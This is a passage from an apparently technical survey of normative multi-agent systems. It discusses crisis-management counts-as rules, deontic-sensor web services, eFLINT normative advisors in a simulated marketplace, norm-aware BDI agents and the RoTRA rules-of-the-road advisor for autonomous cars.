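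This is probably an oversight, since a later passage of the paper treats a zone with more than 500 inhabitants as insecure. An engineer could fix it by adding one constitutive rule without changing the norms, which is the intended benefit of separating the two. But the gap is hard to see in either layer alone, because the norms cover both secure and insecure zones and each constitutive rule is reasonable in itself. An engineer would find that a zone can be neither secure nor insecure only by running the problem case through both layers.

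The definition also depends on a zone's history. A secure zone with 450 inhabitants stays secure after 550 more people arrive, but a zone that had 1,000 inhabitants all along never becomes secure. Different duties can therefore apply in two zones with identical current data, so the reasoner has to store each zone's earlier classification.

De Brito and colleagues demonstrate a prototype on a simplified scenario and leave quantitative analysis for later. Their examples show that engineers can express such changes in one layer at a time, but it is still unknown whether real responders would coordinate better with the system.

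### What the agent has to learn

In one variation, the mayor orders an evacuation by sending the message "evacuate downtown" to the logistic cell (the team that carries it out) instead of placing an object on a table. An engineer replaces one constitutive rule and leaves the norms about ordering evacuations unchanged. But the mayor has to learn about the change. A mayor who places the object out of habit does not order an evacuation, and a software agent with "place launch object" in its plan library would fail in the same way.

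The same problem arises for the officer who says "ok". Suppose that from GRIP-2 upwards only a written report counts as informing a superior. An agent in the officer's position does not need to know the crisis plan, but besides its duty to inform its superior, it must know which acts currently count as informing. It must know this before it acts, because a notice of violation would come too late. It could find out by querying the norm reasoner. It then needs a plan for writing a report. If it has none, a programmer must add one, even though the duty to inform has not changed.

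Sending the agent only the name of the new level would be worse. To act on "GRIP-2", the agent would need its own rules about what GRIP-2 involves, which would put part of the crisis plan back inside the agent. Those rules could easily be wrong. According to NIPV, for example, a mayor has responsibilities and emergency powers in every incident in the municipality, however small, but many people believe that the mayor has a formal role and special powers only at GRIP-3. A system built on that belief would deny a mayor powers that the law grants.

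In another of de Brito and colleagues' variations, the system is more automated, and the mayor's receipt of information about a flood counts as asking for an evacuation. The norm is unchanged, and the record would show that the mayor fulfilled it, but no human being has decided to evacuate anybody. An auditor would have to read the constitutive rule to notice this, and such a rule can look like a technical detail about input devices even when it moves a decision from a person to a machine.

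### Who changes the context

Raising the GRIP level is an exercise of institutional power. When a mayor in Brabant-Noord declares GRIP-3, the level changes. If an ambulance driver says the same words, they count as advice to an official who has the power to raise the level. In urgent cases, the leader of the on-scene team and the regional operational leader may also declare GRIP-3 or GRIP-4. Some of these powers depend on the current level. The commander of a service can move an ordinary response straight to GRIP-2, but after someone has declared GRIP-1, only the leader of the on-scene team or the regional operational leader may do so. The chair of a crisis team decides when to scale it down.

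A norm reasoner could represent all of this with counts-as rules about declarations. The evacuation example is less complete in this respect. A firefighter can make the downtown count as electrically risky by putting an alert object on the table, which gives the firefighters themselves the duty to evacuate. The published rules contain no act that withdraws the alert, so the downtown counts as risky until that firefighter leaves the system. The institution receives the phase of the crisis as ready-made data from sensors and databases. De Brito and colleagues say they do not assume that such sources can judge the phase, so someone else has to judge it.

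Adding a level to the GRIP scale takes more work than moving between existing levels. An engineer who had built a system on four GRIP levels would have had to add more than a label for GRIP-5. The Safety Regions Act has no provision for transferring authority from one region to another, so the chairs have to decide together to scale up. Normally the chair of the region where the emergency began takes the lead, and the others adopt that chair's decisions. The reasoner would need rules for joint declarations and adopted decisions. An agent that receives its duties as data might need no change, unless it acts for one of the chairs.

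Even with complete rules about declarations, people must still make the hardest judgement, which is whether the level suits the emergency. A declaration can be valid even when it does not. NIPV describes a power cut in which a police commander declared GRIP-1. The control room then asked where the on-scene team should go, because a power cut has no scene, and the responders moved to GRIP-2 without such a team. In another large power cut, the organisations needed to coordinate at regional level, but the control room automatically called out an on-scene team as well. A system that derived the teams from the level by a fixed rule would make the same mistake.

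NIPV's *De flexibiliteit van GRIP* recounts that a Dutch government committee chaired by Hoekstra advised in 2013 against applying GRIP rigidly. The committee's rule of thumb is that the services should preferably act together if responders are unsure which form of consultation fits the situation.

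## A permit check by web service: norms delivered as percepts

An agent that must know its duties before it acts needs a connection to the norm reasoner. In *Deontic Sensors* (2018), Julian Padget, Marina De Vos and Charlie Ann Page of the University of Bath run the reasoner as a web service. A *deontic sensor* takes in brute facts about what agents do and returns institutional facts about what they may, must or must not do. The agent receives these institutional facts as *percepts*, the same kind of data it gets from a camera or thermometer.

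Many agent platforms (the software that runs agents and their surroundings) have no component for norms. Others have one built in, so a developer who wants it has to adopt the whole platform. If a web service provides the norms, any platform that can send a web request can use the same ones, and an outside body could inspect and certify them.

There are three kinds of normative percept:

- perm(*A*): the agent may do *A*.
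- pro(*A*): the agent may not do *A*.
- obl(*A*, [*D*, *V*]): the agent must do *A* before deadline *D*, or violation *V* occurs.

A deontic sensor only reports that an action is prohibited, and the agent can still take it. The older platform Ameli instead uses programs called governors to block forbidden actions. An agent with no code for norms would ignore pro(*A*) as an unknown percept, so connecting an existing agent to the service also means extending the agent. *Representing and reasoning about policy for agent-based simulation* (Padget, 2019) lists this step as work to be done.

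### Model, instance, query and output

The service has four operations. Padget's talk has an example about waste water that shows what each one involves.

1. A designer uploads a *model*, which contains the rules. In the example, discharging untreated waste water is illegal, and so is discharging water that is high in mercury.
2. A designer or a platform creates an *instance* of the model by naming the things that the rules apply to. Here these include two factories, two treatment plants and two batches of water.
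3. The platform creates a *query* by sending one or more events, for example that the first plant has treated the second batch and discharged it.
4. The platform reads the *output*. Since the second batch is high in mercury, the discharge is illegal even though the plant treated the water.

The rules are written in the language InstAL (Padget, Elakehal and colleagues, 2016). Its "generates" rules are counts-as rules for events, and other rules then add facts to the institution's current state or remove them.

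In the waste-water model, two of these rules record why a discharge was illegal, either "untreated" or "high mercury". An auditor can see the reason in the output, but only because the designer wrote a rule for each reason. The model is given the fact that the second batch is high in mercury and does not work it out. If a legislature lowered the mercury limit, these rules could stay the same, but someone would have to change the laboratory procedure or the program that classifies the batches.

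Unlike advisors that keep a running institutional state, the service produces a new state for each query and leaves the platform to keep track of which one reflects what really happened. This makes hypothetical questions easy, because the platform can send an act that an agent is only considering, pass on the result and then disregard that state. But if the platform treats the wrong state as current, it will give agents the wrong permissions even if every rule is correct.

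### Alice's three plans

*Deontic Sensors* illustrates the design with an agent called Alice, written in the BDI language Jason. Alice has the goal of performing an act, named simply "action", for which institutions a and b each require a permit. The program has three plans for this goal:

1. If the act is permitted and not prohibited, do it.
2. If a prohibits the act, apply to a for a permit and set the goal again.
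3. If b prohibits the act, apply to b for a permit and set the goal again.

Alice first perceives two prohibitions, one from each institution. Plans 2 and 3 both fit, and Jason by default chooses whichever comes first in the program, so Alice applies to a. The platform reports the application to the service and returns the new percepts, a permission from a and a prohibition from b.

Plan 2 ends by setting the goal again, so Jason goes through the plans once more. Plan 1 does not fit because there is still a prohibition, but plan 3 fits, so Alice applies to b. She then perceives two permissions and performs the act using plan 1.

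Each percept has a label for the institution it came from. According to the Jason documentation, a condition matches a belief only if the belief has all the labels in the condition. Plan 2's condition has the label for institution a, so it matches only prohibitions from a. Plan 1's condition has no institution label, so a prohibition from any institution blocks the plan.

Alice's code contains no permit rules and no web requests, because the platform handles all communication with the service. But plan 1 does contain a legal judgement, that one institution's prohibition outweighs another's permission. This is cautious, but the law may differ, since a national permit might override a local ban, for example. A designer could put that priority into the service using InstAL's "bridge" rules, through which an event in one institution changes the state of another. The permit from institution a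 would then also lift institution b's prohibition, and Alice's code would not need to change.

### Changing the law under Alice

Suppose a stops requiring a permit and allows the act. At the start, Alice now perceives a permission from a and a prohibition from b. Only plan 3 fits, so she applies to b and then acts, without anyone having to edit her program.

To make this change, the designer of a's model has to add a permission for the act to a's starting state, as well as deleting the rules about permits. In InstAL, any event without a permission is prohibited, so deleting the rules alone would leave the act prohibited for good, and Alice would keep applying for a permit that no longer exists.

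Suppose that a new institution, c, also requires a permit. Alice obtains the permits from a and b but still perceives a prohibition from c. The prohibition rules out plan 1, and plans 2 and 3 do not fit because it comes from neither a nor b. Alice has no plan left, so she stops. She has not broken c's rule, but she has failed to reach her goal and may have paid for two useless permits.

The same three plans give the following results for other changes. In each case, the platform has the new rules and passes on the right percepts.

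| Change of law | What Alice perceives | What Alice does |
|---|---|---|
| Permits from a expire after a year | The prohibition from a returns | Applies to a again, then acts |
| a grants permits only to applicants who have paid a fee | The prohibition from a remains after she applies | Applies to a again and again |
| a and b merge into d, which issues a single permit | A prohibition from d | Stops, because no plan mentions d |
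| a requires a report within a week of the act | Permissions, then an obligation to report | Acts but does not report |
| a and b both close, and nobody regulates the act | No normative percepts | Stops, because plan 1 requires a permission |

So the design can handle a change of law if Alice already has a plan for the resulting percepts and the acts in that plan still have the same effect. The expiry rule meets both conditions, but the fee meets only the first, because applying is no longer enough to obtain a permit.

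The reporting duty is the most dangerous change in the table, because if Alice has no plan for it, she breaks the law by doing nothing. An unfamiliar prohibition, by contrast, stops her before she does anything wrong. A cautious programmer could add a plan that calls a human whenever the agent receives an obligation it has no other plan for.

The last row is odd, because Alice stops working when the law disappears. A programmer could fix this by changing plan 1 to require only the absence of a prohibition. But Alice would then also act if the web service broke down and no percepts arrived. Alice cannot tell an unregulated act from a failed connection unless the platform reports the difference.

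To prepare for institution c, a programmer could replace plans 2 and 3 with a general plan to send an application to whichever institution prohibits the action. This would work if c accepted the same kind of application as a and b, but the percept contains only the prohibition and its source, not the act that would lift it. Padget, Elakehal and colleagues also describe using InstAL as an oracle that finds lawful actions leading to a desired state. The platform could use it to find which acts would make c permit the action.

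Alice would still have to turn the answer into a plan. The survey *Planning in BDI agents* notes that an agent with no applicable plan may construct a new one. Battistini's thesis extends a BDI language so that agents can generate plans with language models while they run. Either method could reduce how many changes need a programmer, provided "apply to c" is an act the agent can perform.

Moving the reasoner back into the agent would not solve this problem. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes a BDI agent with a built-in norm engine that adds normative facts to the agent's beliefs. These facts trigger plans, so such an agent would also need a plan for dealing with c.

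### Changing the law in the service

The four operations create models, instances and queries, and read outputs, but none edits an existing model. To change a rule, a designer uploads a new model, which gets its own address. Someone then has to create an instance of the new model and direct the platform to it. If the old model stays online, an auditor can still use it to reproduce earlier decisions.

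The platform also has to carry over what has already happened. If Alice obtained a permit under a's old model, the new instance contains no record of it. The platform can supply her permit as a starting fact or resend the past events. If it does neither, she loses a permit that the new law may not have affected.

Padget, Elakehal and colleagues present their tools as a way to specify static governance and leave norm revision to other research. De Vos (2025), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, still lists norm change among the topics beyond the basics. In the Alice example, her permissions change while the rules stay fixed, and the evaluation in *Deontic Sensors* measures speed rather than the work needed to update the rules.

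### The cost of asking a remote reasoner

Padget, De Vos and Page ran two load tests across a wide-area network, between a laptop and a server with 12 worker processes. They averaged each result over 100 runs and measured the total time from sending the first query to receiving the last answer. In the first test, the laptop sent the queries in batches.

| Queries in the batch | Total time | Time per query |
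|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.546 | 0.273 |
| 25 | 1.21 | 0.0485 |
| 50 | 1.82 | 0.0364 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 0.0240 |
| 250 | 3.49 | 0.0140 |

The paper's text gives the times per query in milliseconds, but its tables give no unit. Half a millisecond would be surprisingly fast for two queries over such a network, so the unit may be seconds. The ratios are safer to use. The largest batch had 125 times as many queries as the smallest but took only about 6.4 times as long, which the paper attributes to network overhead taking more time than the queries themselves.

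The second test simulated several agents at once. With five queries each, five agents and ten agents took the same total time (1.80). With ten queries each, going from 10 agents to 25 raised the total from 2.44 to 4.38, so the time grew more slowly than the number of agents. The service therefore handles many simultaneous queries well.

Alice gains little from this, because she has to wait for one answer before she can choose her next act. Her situation is closer to the batch of two, where each query took almost 20 times as long as in the batch of 250. For her three acts (two applications and the action itself), a platform that consults a and b separately has to create six queries and read six outputs. Waiting times also varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of nearly half the average for the batch of 25.

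Such delays hardly matter for a permit application, but they could matter for an agent that has to check every movement or for a simulation with thousands of agents. The tests don't compare the service with a built-in reasoner, so they don't show how much of the delay comes from keeping the reasoner separate. For simulations on high-performance computers, Padget's talk proposes replacing the web interface with a conventional programming interface. The rules would still be in a component separate from the agent.

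### Matching names and meanings

*Deontic Sensors* requires the agents' action vocabulary to overlap with the institution's, but leaves open how to achieve this. It suggests two starting points: a message format in which the sender states which vocabulary it is using, and an existing standard vocabulary for describing sensors.

In the meantime, a programmer has to write interface code that translates between the two sides. InstAL lets a model's designer choose any names for events and facts. If a's designer renamed "apply for permit" to "request licence" and nobody updated the interface code, Alice's application would have no effect in a's model. The prohibition would remain and she would keep applying, even though the law had not changed.

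A mismatch in meaning is harder to notice. Padget, De Vos and Page state that their design lets the components run separately but does not address their dependence on what the data means or how it is represented. Suppose one institution uses "discharge" for any water that leaves a treatment plant, and another uses it only for water that reaches a river. A plant pumps water into a storage tank outside its grounds, and the platform reports a discharge to both institutions. The second institution's model then returns a violation that never happened. Every component has worked as designed, and the record traces the violation to a real rule and a discharge that, by the second institution's definition, did not occur.

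## A marketplace: buyers and sellers with normative advisors

In a design from the University of Amsterdam, the agents themselves report what has happened, whereas the deontic sensors from Bath rely on the agent platform to do so. Each agent can start a *normative advisor*, a second program that applies a set of norms and records who owes what to whom. The agent reports acts and events to its advisor, which sends back any new duties. Mostafa Mohajeri Parizi, Thomas van Binsbergen, Giovanni Sileno and Tom van Engers presented the design in *A Modular Architecture for Integrating Normative Advisors in MAS*. Mohajeri Parizi's *An Agent-based Approach to the Governance of Complex Cyber-Infrastructures* (2024) gives a fuller account and includes the programs for an example marketplace.

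The buyers, sellers and advisors in this marketplace are all BDI agents, but the advisors have a norm reasoner in place of stored beliefs. An agent can have several advisors, perhaps one for a contract and another for a national statute, and several agents can share an advisor.

### eFLINT and Hohfeld's relations

The norm reasoner runs eFLINT, a language for writing norms that a computer can execute. An eFLINT program consists of a specification of the norms and a scenario to run under them, according to *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025). The specification declares facts, acts, duties and events. Unlike an act, an event, such as the passing of a deadline, has no actor.

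Together these declarations define a *transition system*, a set of possible states with rules for moving between them. A state records which facts are true, including which duties exist and which acts are available. An act *a* creates some facts, *C*(*a*), and terminates others, *T*(*a*). Leaving aside facts that eFLINT derives from other facts, the state *s* then becomes

*s*′ = (*s* \ *T*(*a*)) ∪ *C*(*a*).

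If an act both creates and terminates the same fact, the fact is true afterwards.

The legal concepts come from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who analysed the law as relations between two parties. eFLINT uses two of his pairs:

- **Duty and claim.** If the buyer has a duty to pay, the seller has a claim to the payment.
- **Power and liability.** If the buyer has the power to accept an offer, the seller has a liability, which here means only that the buyer's act can change the seller's legal position.

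In the marketplace, a seller's offer gives the buyer the power to accept. Acceptance creates a duty for the buyer to pay and a duty for the seller to deliver. Each duty ends when it is fulfilled, and the two can be fulfilled in either order.

### One sale

The buyer initially believes that it needs a certain book, that a fair price is 5, and that it has 10 to spend. Suppose a seller offers the book for 5.

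| Event | What the buyer believes and does | Report to the advisor | Message from the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The offer arrives | Compares the price with its beliefs about fairness and money | The seller has made an offer | None |
| The buyer decides to accept | Sends its acceptance and stores the belief that it is pending | None | None |
| The seller acknowledges | Deletes the belief that the acceptance is pending | The buyer has accepted | The buyer must pay 5, and the seller must deliver the book |
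| The buyer pays | Adopts the goal of paying, checks that it has 5 and pays | The buyer has paid 5 | The duty to pay has ended |
| The book arrives | Deletes its expectation of a delivery | The seller has delivered the book | The duty to deliver has ended |

The buyer turns its own duty to pay into a goal and the seller's duty to deliver into an expectation, which it stores as a belief. The plans that handle these duties both check that the message came from the buyer's own advisor, so a seller can't create a debt by sending the buyer a message that looks like a duty.

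The buyer's script contains no rule that accepting an offer creates a debt. If a new law made payment due only after delivery, an engineer could have eFLINT record the price at acceptance and create the duty to pay at delivery. The buyer would then pay later without any change to its script.

The buyer waits for the seller's acknowledgement before reporting its acceptance. In effect, its script contains a rule about when an acceptance becomes binding, a point on which legal systems differ. If the law made an acceptance binding from the moment of sending, a programmer would have to edit the script to move the report to an earlier plan.

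### The bank transfer that counts as payment

The same question arises for payment, because people can pay in cash or by bank transfer but the norms refer only to "paying". Some component needs a rule that classifies a bank transfer as paying, and the design has three places where that rule could go.

The first place is the agent's script. A bank's agent informs the seller that money has arrived, and the seller's plans determine whether the money is payment for a particular item. If so, the seller reports a payment to its advisor. The second place is the advisor's script, where a plan could receive a report of a transfer and pass it to eFLINT as a payment. The third is the *norm base*, the eFLINT specification itself. Mohajeri Parizi gives a rule that makes a completed transfer "sync" with the act of paying if the sender is a buyer and the recipient a seller. When such a transfer occurs,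 eFLINT also carries out the payment. The link works in one direction, so a payment in cash does not produce a bank transfer.

Suppose a new law provides that a transfer counts as payment only if it carries the invoice number.

| Place of the rule | What the agent reports | What an engineer has to edit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's script | A payment | The script of every agent that classifies transfers |
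| The advisor's script | A transfer | A plan in every advisor, but no agent |
| The norm base | A transfer | One rule in the specification, which every advisor then has to load |

With any of the three, the classifying component also needs the invoice number. If the agents have been reporting only the sender, recipient and amount, their reports must change too, even if the rule is in the norm base.

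The published buyer would not benefit from putting the rule in the norm base, although that looks like the best place for updating it. The buyer's script reports a payment immediately after transferring the money, so the script has already classified the transfer as a payment. A buyer that forgot the invoice number would still clear its debt from its own advisor's record. To use the rule in the norm base, a programmer would first have to change the script to report the transfer instead.

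The published rule also shows how much a short counts-as rule can leave out. It doesn't specify the purpose of a transfer, so if the buyer owes the seller 5 for a book and sends 5 to repay a loan, eFLINT ends the duty to pay for the book. Instalments of 3 and 2 would not end the duty, because the rule matches the exact amount. The duty doesn't specify the item either, so two unpaid books at 5 each from the same seller produce a single entry in the record, and one payment of 5 clears it.

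A lawyer could correct these gaps once someone noticed them, but some disagreements would remain. In *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025) describe interpretation and qualification as subjective processes that parties may dispute in court. In their view, software can assess a case unambiguously only after someone has written down an interpretation of the norms and the facts of the case.

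### Changing the rules while the agents run

An engineer can change the norms in this marketplace without stopping the agents. For example, an agent can replace its advisor with one that has a new specification. As at Bath, someone then has to give the new advisor a record of what has already happened. If nobody enters the unfinished sales, a buyer that switches advisors after acceptance but before payment will be unable to report the payment successfully.

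The other way keeps the advisor and its record. eFLINT accepts new declarations and extensions of existing ones while it runs. The original specification doesn't treat late payment as a breach. Mohajeri Parizi suggests adding a violation condition to the duty to pay, for example that a time limit has passed.

Extensions can tighten a deadline more easily than they can relax it. Van Binsbergen and colleagues explain that violation conditions accumulate and that any one of them is enough for a breach. An engineer can shorten a seven-day limit to three days by adding a second condition, but adding a fourteen-day condition has no effect because the seven-day one still applies. To lengthen the limit, the engineer would have to declare the whole duty again, or have stored the number of days as a separate fact from the start.

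The new condition also applies to duties that already exist. A buyer who accepted five days ago under the seven-day limit would be in breach as soon as the engineer added the three-day limit. To exempt such buyers, the condition must also test the date of acceptance, so the specification must record that date.

The buyer might not find out about any of this. The message about its duty includes the seller and the price but no deadline, and the sample advisor reports only when duties begin and end, not when they are violated. This doesn't harm the published buyer, which pays at once if it has the money. A buyer that waited until the last day to pay would need the deadline in the message and a plan that uses it. The reasoner also responds only when another program contacts it, so it can miss a deadline unless something sends it regular clock events.

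It is also unclear who may make such changes. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished primary rules, which tell people what to do, from secondary rules about how to make and change primary rules. Mohajeri Parizi says that eFLINT, like most such systems, concentrates on primary rules, and he presents the advisors as a starting point for the problem of legal change. A buyer that controls its advisor can dismiss it or reset its record, which would erase the record of the debt, but the buyer would still legally owe it. For markets where agents might cheat, he proposes adding a market authority, with its own advisor, that could warn or ban a buyer that refuses to pay.

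### A duty for which the buyer has no plan

Suppose a new law requires buyers to return the packaging. Working only in the norm base, an engineer declares the new duty, extends the act of delivery so that it creates this duty, and declares an act of returning the packaging, which ends the duty.

When the next book arrives, the buyer reports the delivery as usual. eFLINT creates the duty, and the advisor, whose plan for new duties covers every kind, passes it on to the buyer. The buyer has plans only for duties to pay and to deliver, so it presumably stores the message as a belief and, like Alice with her duty to report, does nothing. If the engineer did not add a violation condition, the record will show an open duty indefinitely but never a breach.

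The advisor sends duties as information. If it sent them as goals instead, a missing plan would produce an error. In one of Mohajeri Parizi's software tests, an agent that receives an unknown goal replies that it has no relevant plan. The error would reveal the missing plan, but the advisor would then be setting the agent's goals, and the design is meant to leave the agent free to decide what to do about a duty.

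The agent's script can also change at run time, so a programmer could add a plan for returning packaging without restarting the buyer, though someone still has to write the plan.

A second example in the thesis, a model of a data market, gives the best evidence for the separation. Its four participants run the same script and differ only in their contracts. Mohajeri Parizi concludes that a designer can create new scenarios by writing new contracts, without changing the scripts. This works because the contracts combine the same two acts, sending data and computing a result. A contract that also required a participant to delete the data afterwards would raise the same difficulty as the packaging.

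### Norms in the agent's mind

Earlier designs put obligations directly into the agent's decision-making. The best known is BOID, named after beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. In BOID, obligations compete with desires to influence what the agent does, and the agent uses a feedback loop to consider an action's effects before committing to it.

Besides the difficulty of fitting every source of norms into every agent, Mohajeri Parizi gives three reasons for moving norms out:

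- Several sources of norms, or several interpretations of one source, may apply at once and conflict. Separate modules make it easier to replace one of them or change its priority.
- Researchers still disagree about how to represent norms and reason with them. With an external reasoner, a designer can try another method without rebuilding the agent.
- Most norms concern a whole society, and only a few matter to a given agent at a given moment. An external component can do most of the reasoning.

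These are arguments about engineering convenience, and the thesis does not test them against a BOID agent on the same task.

Designs like BOID are better at the decision after the norm reasoning. Suppose two sellers each offer the buyer a book it needs, at fair prices of 8 and 7. The buyer has 10, so it can afford either book, and it accepts both. It now owes 15. An agent that weighed obligations when choosing its actions could have counted the first debt before accepting the second offer. The published buyer could ask its advisor about existing debts, but its script doesn't.

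The buyer also never considers whether to pay, because a duty to pay always becomes a goal. Mohajeri Parizi suggests that future work could give agents explicit preferences, so that they have a clearer way to choose between following and violating norms. Some older designs already represent this choice. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), an architecture called NoA labels forbidden actions instead of removing them from the agent's options, so the agent can deliberately violate a norm when norms conflict.

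### Buying a ticket or risking the fine

More recently, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, set out this choice as three options an agent should have when it faces a norm: comply by adding steps to its plan, knowingly violate the norm, or choose another plan. They compare seven earlier approaches and find none that supports all three options and also runs on an unmodified BDI platform.

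In the example, an agent has to get to work, and passengers on public transport must have a ticket or pay a fine. The method turns this norm into a goal with three plans. The first violates the norm by doing nothing, the second buys a ticket, and the third is for people to whom the norm doesn't apply. A programmer links the goal to the existing plan for using public transport, at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket. Each plan also lists its good and bad points, such as speed and cost, which the agent compares to choose a plan.

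The example uses relative costs of 3 for a shared ride, 2 for driving, 1 for a ticket and 1.5 for the fine, which already allows for the chance of escaping it. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a number *v*, which is low if it likes contributing to public services. It therefore buys a ticket if

*v* × 1 < 1.5.

Winikoff and colleagues ran the program with an agent that values sustainability. At *v* = 0.5 it bought a ticket, and at *v* = 2 it travelled without one. When they made driving cheaper than both the ticket and the fine, it drove, although it would have taken the train without the ticket rule.

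This agent is better prepared for a new norm than the marketplace buyer, because the programmer who adds the norm also writes the plan for obeying it. But a programmer must edit the agent whenever the law changes. Winikoff and colleagues work through several changes to show that the edits are small. To exempt young children and off-peak travellers over 65, a programmer changes one rule that defines who counts as a paying passenger. Cheaper tickets for holders of a concession card require a new goal with four plans, a new link and another change to that definition. Winikoff and colleagues leave adding norms to a running agent for later work, since it also requires adding plans. Their evaluation uses small, invented scenarios and does not measure how much the extra reasoning slows the agent.

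The two designs could be combined. An advisor could store the ticket rule and report the duty and the fine, and the agent could compare the costs and keep a plan for buying tickets. Changing the fine would then not require editing the agent, but adding a completely new kind of duty still would.

An advisor could also help with bans on situations, such as being on a train without a ticket, which Winikoff and colleagues find hard to handle. The agent has to predict which actions would lead to the banned situation, and BDI platforms generally don't do this. Winikoff and colleagues work around the problem by prohibiting boarding without a ticket. An eFLINT advisor can try out an act, report the resulting legal state and then undo it, so the agent could test "board the train" before boarding. This would be enough for a single act, but a longer plan would also require predicting what other people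 do.

### Acts without permission and acts without power

An agent that considers breaking a norm needs to know what effect the forbidden act would have. At an auction, a bid can be valid even if it is forbidden, whereas a spectator's raised hand does not count as a bid. The marketplace example does not distinguish these cases. Mohajeri Parizi notes that it treats the absence of a power as a prohibition, as access-control systems commonly do.

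The reasoner and the sample advisor depart from the law in opposite ways. If another program submits an unavailable act directly to eFLINT, the reasoner reports a violation but still carries out the act's effects. The advisor first checks whether the act is available, and if it isn't, returns a failure message and submits nothing. The table shows how both handle two cases. In the second, the market has banned a seller from making offers, but the seller's sales are still legally valid.

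| Case | Result in law | eFLINT on its own | eFLINT behind the sample advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer accepts an offer that nobody made | No sale | A violation, but both duties arise | No duties |
| A banned seller makes an offer and a buyer accepts it | A valid sale, and a penalty for the seller | A violation, and both duties arise | No duties, so the record shows no sale |

In the first case, eFLINT on its own wrongly imposes a duty to deliver on a seller who never offered anything. The advisor prevents this, but it also removes the valid sale in the second case. The buyer would then have no recorded duty to pay for a book it has legally bought.

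The version of eFLINT described by van Binsbergen and colleagues can express the difference between power and permission. It separates physical actions, such as raising a hand, from institutional ones, such as placing a bid. In their auction, raising a hand places a bid only if the person is a registered bidder, so a spectator who raises a hand neither places a bid nor commits a violation. A bidder who places a bid without permission commits a violation, but the bid still exists. An engineer can attach the conditions for power to the counts-as rule and the conditions for permission to the institutional act. In the marketplace, the advisor's script would also have to stop filtering out forbidden acts that have legal effects.

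### Same norms, different records

Even if the norms are correct, two advisors can disagree about what has happened. Suppose the seller reports the buyer's acceptance to its advisor as soon as it arrives, then sends an acknowledgement that gets lost. The seller's advisor now records a duty to deliver and a duty to pay. The buyer is still waiting for the acknowledgement, so its advisor records neither.

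The seller delivers the book. The buyer's plan for deliveries covers only those it expects, so the buyer does not report this one to its advisor. The buyer's advisor therefore shows no debt, while the seller's advisor shows an unpaid debt of 5. Both advisors have applied the same norms correctly to the reports they received.

Mohajeri Parizi holds that a marketplace's designer has to ensure consistency, and notes that differences between advisors are useful in simulations of societies. They are a problem when deciding a dispute, because each party can trace its position to a rule and a recorded event. A shared advisor would keep a single record, but all the agents would have to report to it and trust whoever ran it. The thesis argues that central monitoring takes a lot of resources in large systems and that participants may want to keep their policies private.

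Each participant in the data market therefore has its own advisor, which holds only the part of the contract that concerns that participant. A data owner sends data to a computing firm, which runs an algorithm on it and passes the result to the algorithm's owner. The algorithm's owner then computes a final result for a customer. The customer's advisor lists the algorithm owner's duty to send this final result from the beginning, while the algorithm owner's advisor lists it only after the computing firm has done its part.

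If the data owner never sends the data, the customer's record shows that the algorithm's owner has failed to deliver, but the algorithm owner's record contains no duty to deliver. The customer's record is correct only if the algorithm's owner promised the result regardless of what the others did, rather than on condition that they did their part. The engineer who divides the contract among the advisors has to find out which promise was made before the market opens, because neither advisor's share of the contract is enough to settle it.

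## The UK Highway Code: advice to autonomous cars

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (Collenette, Dennis and Fisher, 2022) describes a norm reasoner for autonomous cars called RoTRA, short for Rules of the Road Advisor. The car sends RoTRA a description of its situation, RoTRA returns the actions that the rules of the road require or recommend, and the car decides what to do. In the marketplace, the advisor receives offers and payments as messages with definite meanings, but a car has to work out what is happening on the road from cameras and other sensors before any program can apply a rule.

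The rules come from the Highway Code, the official guide for road users in England, Scotland and Wales. According to the Code's *Introduction*, rules with the word "MUST" are legal requirements, and anyone who disobeys one commits a criminal offence. Ignoring a rule with "should" is not an offence in itself, but a court may use it as evidence in deciding who is liable.

Collenette and colleagues want to solve two problems. The first is that countries have different rules of the road, and building a separate system for each is inefficient and makes errors more likely. The second is that regulators need to check that a car's behaviour follows from the rules, but manufacturers are often unwilling to share their code, and parts of it may be neural networks that are hard to inspect.

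### How RoTRA finds a rule

A query to RoTRA has three parts: a context (standard driving or an emergency), a list of beliefs about the car and the road, and a list of intentions. Each stored rule has the same three parts and a set of actions labelled "must" or "should". A rule *r* applies in a situation *s* if and only if

beliefs(*r*) ⊆ beliefs(*s*), intentions(*r*) ⊆ intentions(*s*) and context(*r*) = context(*s*).

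For example, one rule applies whenever a car reports the belief that a traffic light is red and the intention to approach it. The rule's action is "must stop at the white line". RoTRA returns the actions of all the rules that apply.

Collenette and colleagues analysed all 307 rules of the Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in the logic programming language Prolog. They left out rules for other road users, such as people in powered wheelchairs, and rules that make no sense for a machine, such as the one against wearing tinted glasses in poor visibility. They split some of the remaining rules into several Prolog rules. Where the Code repeats itself, they kept both versions so that people could compare the program with the text, which is also the purpose of isomorphism.

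Each car runs its own copy of RoTRA, so it doesn't have to wait for a remote server. A sample query with 15 beliefs and one intention took about a thousandth of a second on a desktop computer.

Under the subset test, extra beliefs can add advice but never remove it. Collenette and colleagues found an implicit hierarchy in the Code, in which officers override temporary signs, temporary signs override permanent ones, and permanent signs override everyday rules, but they did not model it. So if a police officer waved a car through a red light, the car would still get the advice to stop, along with any advice about obeying the officer.

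RoTRA leaves the car to resolve conflicts between rules, such as when an officer waves it through a red light. Collenette and colleagues expect the choice to be easy when a "must" conflicts with a "should", but the officer and the light both create a "must". Either the car needs its own rule that officers override lights, or an engineer has to add the condition "no officer is directing traffic" to the rule about red lights. With that condition, the car would have to report at every red light whether an officer is directing traffic.

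### A driving test in a grid world

Collenette and colleagues tested RoTRA in a simulated world made of cells. Each car can observe only the cells near it, and all the cars move at the same time. The cars under test try to finish as quickly as possible. One follows all of RoTRA's advice, while another, which Collenette and colleagues call "morally bankrupt", follows only the advice labelled "must".

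| Scenario | Car that follows all advice | Car that follows only "must" |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Obeys the light | Obeys the light |
| Slow vehicle ahead | Overtakes safely and returns to the left lane | Overtakes safely but stays in the overtaking lane |
| Right turn across oncoming traffic | Waits for the traffic to pass, then turns | Turns in front of the traffic |

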